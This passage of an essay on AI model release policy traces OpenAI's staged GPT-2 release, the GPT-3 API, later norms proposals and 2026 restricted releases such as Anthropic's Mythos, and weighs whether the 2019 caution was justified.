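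Both explanations can be true. Monitoring shows how people use a product, whereas a reviewer sees it only as its developer presents it. But monitoring cannot stop a harmful product before anyone has used it, and it misses deceptions such as Porr's. To show that the change made people safer, OpenAI would have had to publish how often customers broke the rules before and after it, and how long it took to stop them.

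OpenAI launched ChatGPT three weeks after the last of these changes in 2022, although its rules two years earlier had treated such open-ended products as especially prone to misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI returned to some of its 2020 caution by requiring companies to get permission before giving their customers direct access to its models. Companies that only use the models to run a feature of their product don't need permission.

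### What control over each use achieves

Shevlane, who studied the API for his thesis, thinks it is a far better way to limit misuse than staged release. A small GPT-2 was worse than a large one at almost all tasks, including harmless ones, so releasing the small one first was a crude way to reduce harm. With an API, the model's developer can allow customer service and forbid political campaigning on the same model. Shevlane noticed that the API also led OpenAI to consider more kinds of harm. Its rules for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and sorting tweets by political opinion, none of which had come up in the debate over GPT-2. He suggests that people think harder about a risk when they can do something about it.

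The API also addressed the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy in which the effects of a technology usually become clear only when it is too widespread to control. OpenAI could see many of GPT-3's effects early and could withdraw anyone's access at any time.

More surprisingly, Shevlane disputes many researchers' view that published models are democratic because anyone can use them. He argues that wide use does not give the public any say over what people do with a model. If thousands of products depend on one company's API, a regulator can order that company to refuse a harmful use and check whether it has obeyed. Enforcing the same rule against everyone who has downloaded the weights would be much harder. Cameron told him that small companies like OpenAI should not be deciding what people may do with technology, but had to because there was no decent regulation. The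 argument is therefore strongest where governments regulate, since elsewhere the decision is left to the company's own judgement.

An API also doesn't stop ideas from spreading. GPT-3 showed that making a language model much larger gave it new abilities, and anyone with enough money could act on that. Leahy thought OpenAI had done nearly all the damage the moment it published the paper.

### The company as judge, and what researchers could not see

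OpenAI earned money from every product it approved, and it alone decided what to approve. Refusing a small developer such as Rohrer cost the company almost nothing. Withdrawing permission from a whole category of products would have upset many paying customers, and as Shevlane points out, this gave OpenAI a reason to avoid it. Commercial pressure could also make the company too strict, since one scandal might cost more than a hundred small customers were worth. OpenAI could have addressed the suspicion that money influenced its decisions by reporting how many requests it refused, why, and how large the refused customers were. An outside body that heard appeals would have addressed it better. Developers in 2021 could write to the reviewers, and today's policies allow appeals, but both go to OpenAI itself.

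Researchers both gained and lost from the change. A few months into the API's beta, OpenAI was giving free access to more than 15 universities, compared with four named partners for the full GPT-2. Once the waiting list ended, any academic in a supported country could sign up. Researchers used the API to measure GPT-3's bias against Muslims and its tendency to repeat common falsehoods. According to Cameron, outsiders also got much better code out of the model than OpenAI's staff had.

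But researchers using the API could study only what the model wrote, not its weights, its internal activity or its training data, and this made some questions impossible to answer. For example, if GPT-3 solves a puzzle, a researcher who cannot search the training data may be unable to tell whether the model worked out the answer or had memorized it. Leahy's group trained simple programs to detect qualities such as rudeness from the activity inside its own models, which nobody could have done through the API, and found that the second-to-last layer held the most information.

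The volume of use also caused difficulties. One language researcher told Shevlane about a student who had to ration her experiments to make her quota last the month. A group with free access briefly became OpenAI's third-biggest customer, and the company had to bring up the cost.

These limits changed Leahy's mind about openness. In 2019 he had kept his copy of GPT-2 private to protect the norm that OpenAI was trying to create. He now wanted to publish a copy of GPT-3, because he thought researchers without money needed to understand such models before much more dangerous ones arrived. Robin answered that researchers studying the internal workings of models could still learn a great deal from smaller, public ones. In 2021 that was a fair reply for basic questions, but not for abilities that appear only in the largest models.

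OpenAI has since removed some of the limits and added others. Customers have been able to fine-tune GPT-3 through the API since December 2021. The current usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so an outsider may need OpenAI's consent to look for dangerous behaviour in its models.

### What became of the team

The policy team lost its leader, Jack Clark, and one of its main researchers, Amanda Askell, within months of the GPT-3 API's launch. Clark left OpenAI around the end of 2020 with a group of researchers who founded Anthropic, and Askell joined them there. The founders did not publicly criticise OpenAI at the time. Many onlookers guessed that they had objected to its commercial direction, and usually gave the API as the example.

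Brundage stayed and took over policy research. By 2022 the team had fewer roles than it had under Clark, because another team now handled most dealings with governments. This may have made the researchers more independent, since they did not have to defend the company's position to officials. It also gave them fewer ways to put pressure on their own management.

The launch of ChatGPT suggests that OpenAI could release a product without wide consultation. According to an article quoted by Willison, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. The article does not specify whether Brundage's team was among them.

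Brundage later led a team called AGI Readiness, which advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for much more capable AI. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other parts of the company. He said he wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased than an employee can be. He accepted that a company might reasonably restrict what its staff published, but said so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output that it was hard to write about everything he thought important. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release, Fortune (2025) reported.

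OpenAI still had internal checks after his team ended. In an update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the board, set up in May 2024, can delay a major release until it is satisfied about safety. Clark had hoped in 2019 for "real controls" of this kind. On paper, they are stronger than any the policy team is known to have had. But other people hold them, and a committee that oversees releases is no substitute for staff whose main job is to study the effects of those releases.

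The nearest successor to the original team in 2026 is probably a new group called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reported in June that Ball, a former White House adviser, would lead the group and work on OpenAI's internal governance and its policy for the most advanced AI. He has often criticised the industry and the government. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company would not always agree with him and welcomed this. Neither man mentioned any power to delay a release, so Ball will apparently have to persuade his colleagues, as Clark did.

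A separate global affairs team under Chris Lehane handles lobbying. It hired three more people for state policy in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, and is encouraging large states to adopt similar AI laws that would together serve as a national standard. Axios credits OpenAI with influencing the laws of California and New York. OpenAI now has both lobbyists and policy researchers, but in separate teams, a division much like the one Clark complained about in 2019.

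## Whether staged and restricted release became a norm

OpenAI's staff hoped that withholding GPT-2 would change how other laboratories published their models. In 2026 the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, and two of them have offered new models to selected organisations before offering them to the public. These policies combine three practices with different causes, so they do not by themselves show that the GPT-2 precedent succeeded.

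In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model over time and learns from each step. In a restricted release, it decides who may use the model, or for what. A developer may also withhold the weights for profit, because it cannot easily sell the use of a model that anyone can download. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and gave a few partners limited access, but it sold nothing and eventually published the weights. With GPT-3, it widened access in stages, restricted who could use the model or for what, and withheld the weights for profit.

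### What OpenAI asked other laboratories to do

OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 made three recommendations to people working in AI. The first was to develop frameworks for weighing harms against benefits before publication, a task Solaiman and colleagues had found difficult. They admitted that nobody knew how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially once users could fine-tune them. They suggested considering, among other things, how much time and expertise someone needs to produce text of a given quality with and without a model's help.

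They also wanted laboratories to share the work of analysing risks. OpenAI had negotiated separately with each partner and concluded that no single agreement would suit everyone. It suggested vetting a group once and letting that group study several models on the same terms. But every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely, and researchers left out of such schemes fall further behind.

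The last recommendation was better communication between laboratories. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies of GPT-2. Before the announcement, it did not know whether anyone else would soon publish a similar model. The effect of withholding a model depends on this, but companies have commercial reasons to keep unpublished work secret.

A company could follow all three recommendations and still publish every model in full on the day it finished training.

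### Impact statements and the Partnership on AI

In June 2019 OpenAI began working with the Partnership on AI on a project about publication norms. Over the next two years the Partnership held workshops and studied how biologists and computer security researchers handle risky findings. The result, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), has six recommendations for three groups:

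- Researchers should report what is new in their work, what it might lead to and how much computing it took. They should also make a habit of discussing the consequences.
- Research managers should review possible harms earlier in a project, and praise staff who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences. They should have a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish.

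The Partnership wanted a separate process because judging a danger and finding ways to reduce it takes different expertise from judging the quality of research. The ordinary reviewers would assess only how well the authors had discussed the consequences. A panel with wider expertise would decide what to do about a dangerous paper, and could ask the authors to remove details, release the work in stages or share the code only with vetted people. The panel was to look beyond the risks that authors described, because authors who feared rejection might play them down. In these proposals, staged release is a remedy for unusual cases rather than the normal way to publish.

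The Partnership described both GPT-2's release and a 2020 rule at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as pilots of responsible publication. The rule required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, which did not count towards the page limit. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that also covered research ethics and whether others could reproduce the results. Some researchers told the Partnership that they felt responsible for the effects of their work but had little idea what to do about them.

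GPT-2 may have made a rule like the NeurIPS one easier to accept, but the idea is older. The Partnership's proposal for peer review builds on one that a group of computer scientists published in March 2018, almost a year before OpenAI's announcement. The NeurIPS rule also required much less of researchers than OpenAI had required of itself, since an author could describe a serious danger and still publish everything.

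The Partnership also suggested sorting AI research by risk, as biologists do. Its signs of higher risk included making an activity vastly more scalable and helping to impersonate people, and GPT-2 arguably did both. But the Partnership could only give advice, and conferences have no power over a company that publishes a model on its own website. The white paper acknowledged that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding work for safety or to protect valuable technology.

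### A board to advise on early access

Three years after GPT-2, the field still had no agreed rules. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, describe how differently developers behaved. EleutherAI, Meta and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public an API, while Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. Liang and colleagues thought it was a mistake for each developer to set its policy alone, since one careless release could harm everybody. They proposed a review board to help decide which outside researchers should get access to a model:

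1. A developer announces which models it can offer and what research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages, which explains the purpose, the kind of access needed and how the researcher will manage the risks.
3. At least three board members review it, including one from the developer, and may question the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or a delay, and the developer makes the final decision.

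The rest of the board would come from universities, other companies and civil society. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from many such decisions about particular models and researchers. They thought these decisions would be easier to argue about than general principles.

The board would not have been fully neutral, because the developer would have had a seat on it and made the final decision. Its main power would have been publicity, since any developer that rejected its advice would have done so publicly. That might have influenced a company that cared about its standing among researchers, but a company could have avoided that pressure by never joining. The plan also covered only research, so it would not have affected which customers got a new model first, and in 2026 developers still choose their own early users.

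The proposal shows that the GPT-2 episode influenced people who study how AI models are released. Liang and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2019 report when they recommend releasing models in stages, and they cite the policy team's paper on cooperation when they discuss the economic pressure on developers. They also thank Brundage, Clark and Solaiman for comments.

### The scale from closed to open

After leaving OpenAI for Hugging Face, Solaiman proposed a six-level scale of ways to release a model in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

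| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as it comes out | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| API | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves | Meta's OPT |
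| Fully open | Also examine the training data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

The more open a release is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study the model, but the less control its developer has over misuse. Staged release does not fit well on a scale of openness, because it is a way of moving between levels. OpenAI first hosted its image generator DALL·E 2 and added an API seven months later. Stability AI also planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

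Solaiman also plotted how developers had first released their models between 2018 and 2022. She found that openness was usual until GPT-2, and that restricted access became more common afterwards. The timing fits the idea that OpenAI set a precedent, but models also became much larger and more expensive in those years, and big companies built more of them. Most language models with fewer than six billion parameters were still released openly or nearly so, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. EleutherAI and BigScience, which had nothing to sell, published as much as they could. This suggests that GPT-2 did not persuade developers in general to be careful, although both groups were founded on openness and so were the least likely to change.

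Restricted release never became the norm for models overall. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, cites a finding by Britain's competition regulator that open release was the most common approach for publicly disclosed models in August 2023. This is compatible with Solaiman's result, because a start-up's small model counts as much as GPT-4 in a tally of models.

### OpenAI publishes weights again

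In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released both models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, on the same day, rather than starting with the smallest as it had in 2019.

OpenAI tested the larger model for misuse before releasing it. Sam Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, saying that nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI's researchers then fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its threshold for high risk in both subjects. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other models that people could already download.

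This test addressed the problem of how to compare models once users can fine-tune them, which Solaiman and colleagues had described in 2019. It shares a weakness with OpenAI's staged release, because each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available while public models keep getting more capable. But the test measured the danger of the model OpenAI was about to publish, whereas with staged release the company had to infer that danger from what people did with a smaller model.

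Many other developers publish weights without stages, among them Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Some keep their strongest models private, but companies commonly announce a model and publish its weights on the same day. The wish to attract users and weaken competitors that sell access is often enough to explain this. A norm that these companies do not share cannot reliably delay the spread of a capability.

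### Models for selected users first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* says no major developer had considered a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. The article overlooks Google's early 2020 chatbot, which the company withheld over safety and bias, though with much less publicity.

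Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. More than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing and explained that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

Anthropic had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, its model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's figures, but the makers of the affected software could check the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

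Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to partners it had vetted, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* says Fable 5 was the same model with added limits on what users could do. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thought Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he compares the affair to GPT-2 and complains that Anthropic merely added some guardrails before selling a model it had called too dangerous.

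Whether he is right depends on how well the guardrails work. OpenAI could not rely on guardrails for GPT-2, because anyone who downloaded the weights could have removed a filter. Anthropic also kept the less restricted version from the public. According to announcements collected on the page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and again released its next model, Mythos 5.1, only to a small vetted group. The announcements also show that Anthropic did not always control access. American export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic needed the government's approval to restore access for some American organisations.

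Google did something similar in October, but for a much shorter time. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and offered it first to selected people who defend computer systems. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, says Google was also taking part in the American government's voluntary testing of models before release. Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company opened the model to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that costs at least $100 a month. Google could fix some urgent flaws in those thirteen days, but it could hardly study the effects of the first stage on society.

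Later that month, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. The pause had no stated length. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model during further testing. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this disclosure but conflates the pause with the six-week training delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay separately.

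Anthropic's restricted release had a condition for ending, which OpenAI's 2019 delay largely lacked. Anthropic can test whether a classifier catches more harmful requests than before, whereas OpenAI was waiting partly for society to get used to machine-written text. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it.

| Model | How access widened | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Larger versions over nine months, with four research partners | Yes |
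| GPT-3, 2020 | Approved applicants first, anyone in a supported country after 17 months | No |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Both sizes on the same day, after tests | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, 2026 | Selected organisations first, a limited version for the public after nine weeks | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | Selected defenders first, paying users after 13 days | No |

### What the precedent changed

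Releasing a model one size at a time did not catch on. In 2019 the engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder, said the method was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. The Decoder says it did so in an unexpected way, because companies came to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. This fairly describes most releases after GPT-3, though companies would have done much of this anyway because they needed to sell a reliable product. Anthropic has kept part of the reasoning behind staged release. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering anything like Mythos to the public.

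The 2019 episode more plausibly influenced the practice of announcing a dangerous ability, withholding the model and explaining why. Clark helped found Anthropic, as did Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were also among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. The people who ran the GPT-2 release were therefore able to repeat the approach. But they may have acted alike both times only because they held the same beliefs, and they might have withheld Mythos even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 at once.

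Glasswing can also be explained by computer security practice, since it was responsible disclosure on a large scale. OpenAI had also called its handling of GPT-2 responsible disclosure, but its partners could only study the model and its effects, while Glasswing's partners used the model they were given to repair their own products. Google's programme for defenders came more than six months after Glasswing, so if Google copied anyone, it was probably Anthropic.

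The best evidence of GPT-2's influence would be interviews with the people who planned these releases. Shevlane's interviews showed that Hugging Face and AI21 held back in 2019 partly out of respect for OpenAI, which their release dates alone could not have shown. Anthropic's or Google's planning documents from 2026 would also show influence if they discuss GPT-2 as an example to follow or a mistake to avoid. If they discuss only software flaws, government requests and the cost of computing, the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

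The law explains little of the pattern so far. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an April 2026 note from the law firm CMS, says release decisions are broadly up to the companies and describes the European Union's rules as the most comprehensive. It adds that shareholders and fierce competition may make restraint difficult. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, jumped in November on news of the pause. One day's price is weak evidence, but if investors reward caution, a pause does not prove that a company is sacrificing money for safety.

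A company that has spent heavily on a model has an obvious commercial reason to keep its weights private, with or without a precedent. The best way to distinguish this motive from caution is to see what a developer does after the danger it cited has passed. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full once others had released comparable models and it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It kept GPT-3's weights private even after people could download stronger models for free, when withholding them could no longer prevent much harm.

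## Whether the caution was justified on what was known in 2019

The harm OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear on any scale that researchers have documented. Some critics conclude that OpenAI raised a false alarm, while some of the people who withheld the model say they acted reasonably given what they knew. The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI gave a new account of its decision, and again in 2026, when companies withheld much stronger models.

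### Clark's verdict after five years

Jack Clark reviewed the decision in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2024). He found that every misuse OpenAI had listed in February 2019 had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later. The effects also seemed less serious than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been low-grade content that people published to make money, which OpenAI had not listed.

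Clark blamed the error partly on the kind of attacker the staff had imagined. They had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few organisations, even among intelligence agencies, have that much skill and money. Misuse grew when simple websites let anyone use such models, as had already happened with synthetic images. OpenAI's staff had partly recognised this by November 2019, when they wrote that easier-to-use tools might change the risk.

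He also conceded that OpenAI had done too few experiments. For example, it had no experiment to support its warning that people would use language models to impersonate others online. He made an exception for a comparison of synthetic and real news articles, which he thought had given the discussion some basis in fact. He may have meant the Cornell surveys, which came months after the decision.

Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often predict how others will misuse it, but are bad at predicting when, how widely and with what effect. A policy designed for one predicted danger may therefore be useless or harmful if the danger arrives late or in another form. He preferred a few measures that would help whatever happened, such as government monitoring of what AI systems can do, which OpenAI had recommended in the GPT-2 announcement. He was wary of licences for AI developers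 and of rules that would make open models harder to release, because governments seldom give up powers.

He also doubted that anyone could have controlled the technology for long. By his rough and deliberately cautious estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. This is a good argument against trying to withhold such a model permanently, but a weaker one against a delay of a few months, because the 2024 price has no bearing on how many people could afford to train a copy in the summer of 2019.

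In the same essay, Clark objected to proposals to temporarily shut down AI development worldwide. Two years later he helped propose a way for leading developers to slow down together. The proposals differ, and he had conceded in 2024 that strong regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

### OpenAI's new account and Brundage's reply

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from early 2025, linked the GPT-2 decision to a view the company had since given up, that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, a laboratory could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had done this with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and followed a principle it called iterative deployment, releasing each system, learning from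 how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz quotes this passage with "disproportionate" where the page now has "outsized", so OpenAI apparently softened it. Both words imply that GPT-2 did not deserve so much caution, although OpenAI did not call the decision a mistake.

Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected on X. He wrote that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He denied that any of this depended on expecting a sudden jump.

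The evidence from 2019 mostly supports him on that point. OpenAI gave misuse of text generators as its reason, and a person can fear spam without any theory of how artificial general intelligence will arrive. OpenAI was also practising for later systems, but that reason does not require a sudden jump either. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019), Clark argued that if researchers succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, they would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI was creating some.

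Brundage's description is also tidier than the events, since OpenAI announced its plan for a gradual release only in May 2019.

He was more worried about future decisions. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would dismiss concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. But in the same statement, OpenAI says the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize", and that it may limit risky systems to trusted users. Under those principles, it could have handled GPT-2 much as it did. OpenAI does not specify how much evidence should be enough to delay a release, and leaves hard cases to its safety framework. A month later, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

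Mowshowitz defended the 2019 decision on different grounds. Critics had wanted the full model published immediately, when nobody knew what people would do with it. People turned out to do "nothing" with it, but he thought the purpose of gradual release was to find this out while OpenAI could still stop. That was only partly possible with GPT-2, because OpenAI could have cancelled the next release at any stage but could not withdraw the models it had already published. Mowshowitz thinks gradual release works best when developers keep control of the model, and works only if they use what they learn to decide when to stop.

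Learning from one system also helps less if the next is very different. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. Researchers disagreed in 2019 about whether GPT-2 was a minor change.

### Judging a precaution before the outcome is known

Someone who insures a house that never burns down has not made a mistake. The decision depends on how likely a fire seemed and what the insurance cost. For GPT-2, delay was worthwhile if

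p × f × H > C

Here p is the chance, on the evidence of February 2019, that immediate publication would cause serious harm, and H is the size of that harm. f is the share of the harm that a delay would prevent, and C is the loss the delay would cause. This simplifies the decision by treating harm as all or nothing and ignoring the value of what OpenAI might learn while it waited.

A false alarm may also make people less likely to believe later warnings. If K is that cost, and it arises only when no harm appears, the condition becomes

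p × f × H > C + (1 − p) × K

Nobody knows the true values. For illustration, suppose the loss of credibility would be twice as bad as the delay, and the harm 50 times as bad.

| Share of harm the delay prevents | Lowest p that justifies delay, ignoring credibility | Lowest p, counting credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4% | 11% |
| A fifth | 10% | 25% |
| A twentieth | 40% | 67% |

Two people who both see a 20% chance of harm can disagree about whether to delay a release. If one expects a delay to prevent half the harm, and the other expects rivals to copy the model so soon that a delay would prevent only a twentieth of it, the first should wait and the second should publish. OpenAI and Zachary Lipton disagreed in roughly this way, since Lipton accepted the danger but expected other laboratories to catch up within a month or two.

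The absence of harm is some evidence about how likely harm was, but it counts much more against an estimate of 90% than against one of 10%, under which harm was already unlikely. OpenAI gave no figure, but it said it was not sure that its decision was right, which suggests an estimate well short of certainty.

When no harm follows a precaution, people often can't tell whether the precaution worked or the danger was imaginary. This is less of a problem for GPT-2, because OpenAI eventually published the full model and still no large harm became known. The nine-month delay could have prevented much harm only if people had used it to prepare, and in November 2019 the best detector of GPT-2 text was still too inaccurate to use alone.

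A laboratory that withholds a model should have reasons for its estimates of p and f that others can examine, because anyone can justify delaying almost any technology by imagining a large enough H.

### What OpenAI could have found out first

In February 2019, GPT-2's fluency and Russia's use of fake accounts in the 2016 election gave some reason to think the danger was real. OpenAI could have gathered better evidence before deciding how to release the model.

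If a timed trial had shown that GPT-2 made people only slightly faster at writing fake comments, for example, the estimate of p should have fallen. OpenAI could also have tested the assumption that Clark later criticised by asking people with ordinary computer skills to produce harmless imitation spam with the model within a day. Failure would have meant that few people could misuse the model until someone made it easier to use.

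OpenAI knew little about how people were using text generators weaker than GPT-2, but companies that filter spam might have known. If spammers were ignoring these programs, they probably already had all the text they needed. GPT-2 would have been a more serious threat if spammers were using the programs but were held back by the poor quality of the output.

Pornographic deepfake videos had shown that misuse could follow quickly once tools were easy to get. But their makers abused individuals, while OpenAI's staff worried most about political disinformation. The videos were therefore stronger evidence that people would use GPT-2 for harassment than for propaganda.

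To estimate f, OpenAI needed to know how soon others would publish a similar model. It could have asked other laboratories about their plans, though some would have refused to answer. Clark now suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because they would have been less eager to prove OpenAI wrong. His explanation fits the two Brown students better than it fits Salesforce.

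On this evidence, a short delay was defensible in February, but OpenAI's failure to run cheap tests first is harder to defend. The case for waiting also weakened during the year. Once the Brown students published their model in August, withholding OpenAI's could prevent almost no misuse, so OpenAI could justify waiting until November only to finish the staged release as an example for other developers.

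### What nine months cost researchers

Researchers waited almost nine months for the full model, or about six if the Brown students' copy was good enough for their work. MIT Technology Review reported in August that people were already using GPT-2 for code completion, grammar help and medical question-answering systems, so the delay did not prevent all useful applications.

The staged release led some groups to duplicate OpenAI's work. At least five had replicated GPT-2 by August. If each spent about $50,000 on computing, the Brown students' figure for one training run, together they spent at least $250,000. This estimate of the waste is rough, because it omits any failed runs and includes companies that would have trained their own models anyway.

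Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. He thought large language models were the best tools for detecting text generated by the same models. His claim about slower countermeasures is plausible for research that needed to fine-tune the full GPT-2, but less convincing for ordinary detection, which researchers could study with Grover and OpenAI's published samples.

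Nobody appears to have measured the total loss. Researchers could estimate it by counting the papers that used each version of GPT-2 in the months after its release and asking their authors which experiments they had postponed. The known losses look modest compared with the harm OpenAI feared, but only the losses were certain.

### Whether the false alarm weakened later warnings

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where part of the Grover team worked, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". A quieter delay would have hindered researchers about as much and damaged public trust less, but it would have given outsiders less chance to examine OpenAI's reasons.

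When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, commentators recalled GPT-2. Marcus called both episodes the same routine of "scare, hype, release", run by some of the same people. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026) also compares the launch to OpenAI's early methods but says Anthropic's caution may be justified. Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, thought that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to build buzz, but he expected the caution to be justified this time.

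The false alarm over GPT-2 seven years earlier evidently made people suspicious of Anthropic's warning about Mythos, but not all of them dismissed it. Within days of the announcement, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks. Better evidence probably helped. Scientific American reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and found that it succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, though the simulated targets had very weak defences. OpenAI had no comparable outside test in February 2019.

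The loss of trust may still be real, and it may hurt people other than those who raised the alarm. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". An exaggerated warning can bring a company attention while making people more likely to doubt the next person with a serious concern. In November 2026, for example, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the fears of staff who could not show the public the models that worried them.

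Developers could reduce this problem by attaching a probability and a date to each warning. If a company gives ten warnings, each with a 10% probability, about one should come true, and nine that don't would not discredit the company. Without these figures, critics can treat every harmless release as a failed prediction, and the company can always say that the danger is still to come.

Researchers could also test how GPT-2 affected people's response to later warnings. They could show people a warning about a new model, remind a random half of them about GPT-2 first, and compare how seriously the two groups take it. If they also varied whether the warning came with an independent test result, they could learn how much evidence it takes to overcome the memory of a false alarm.
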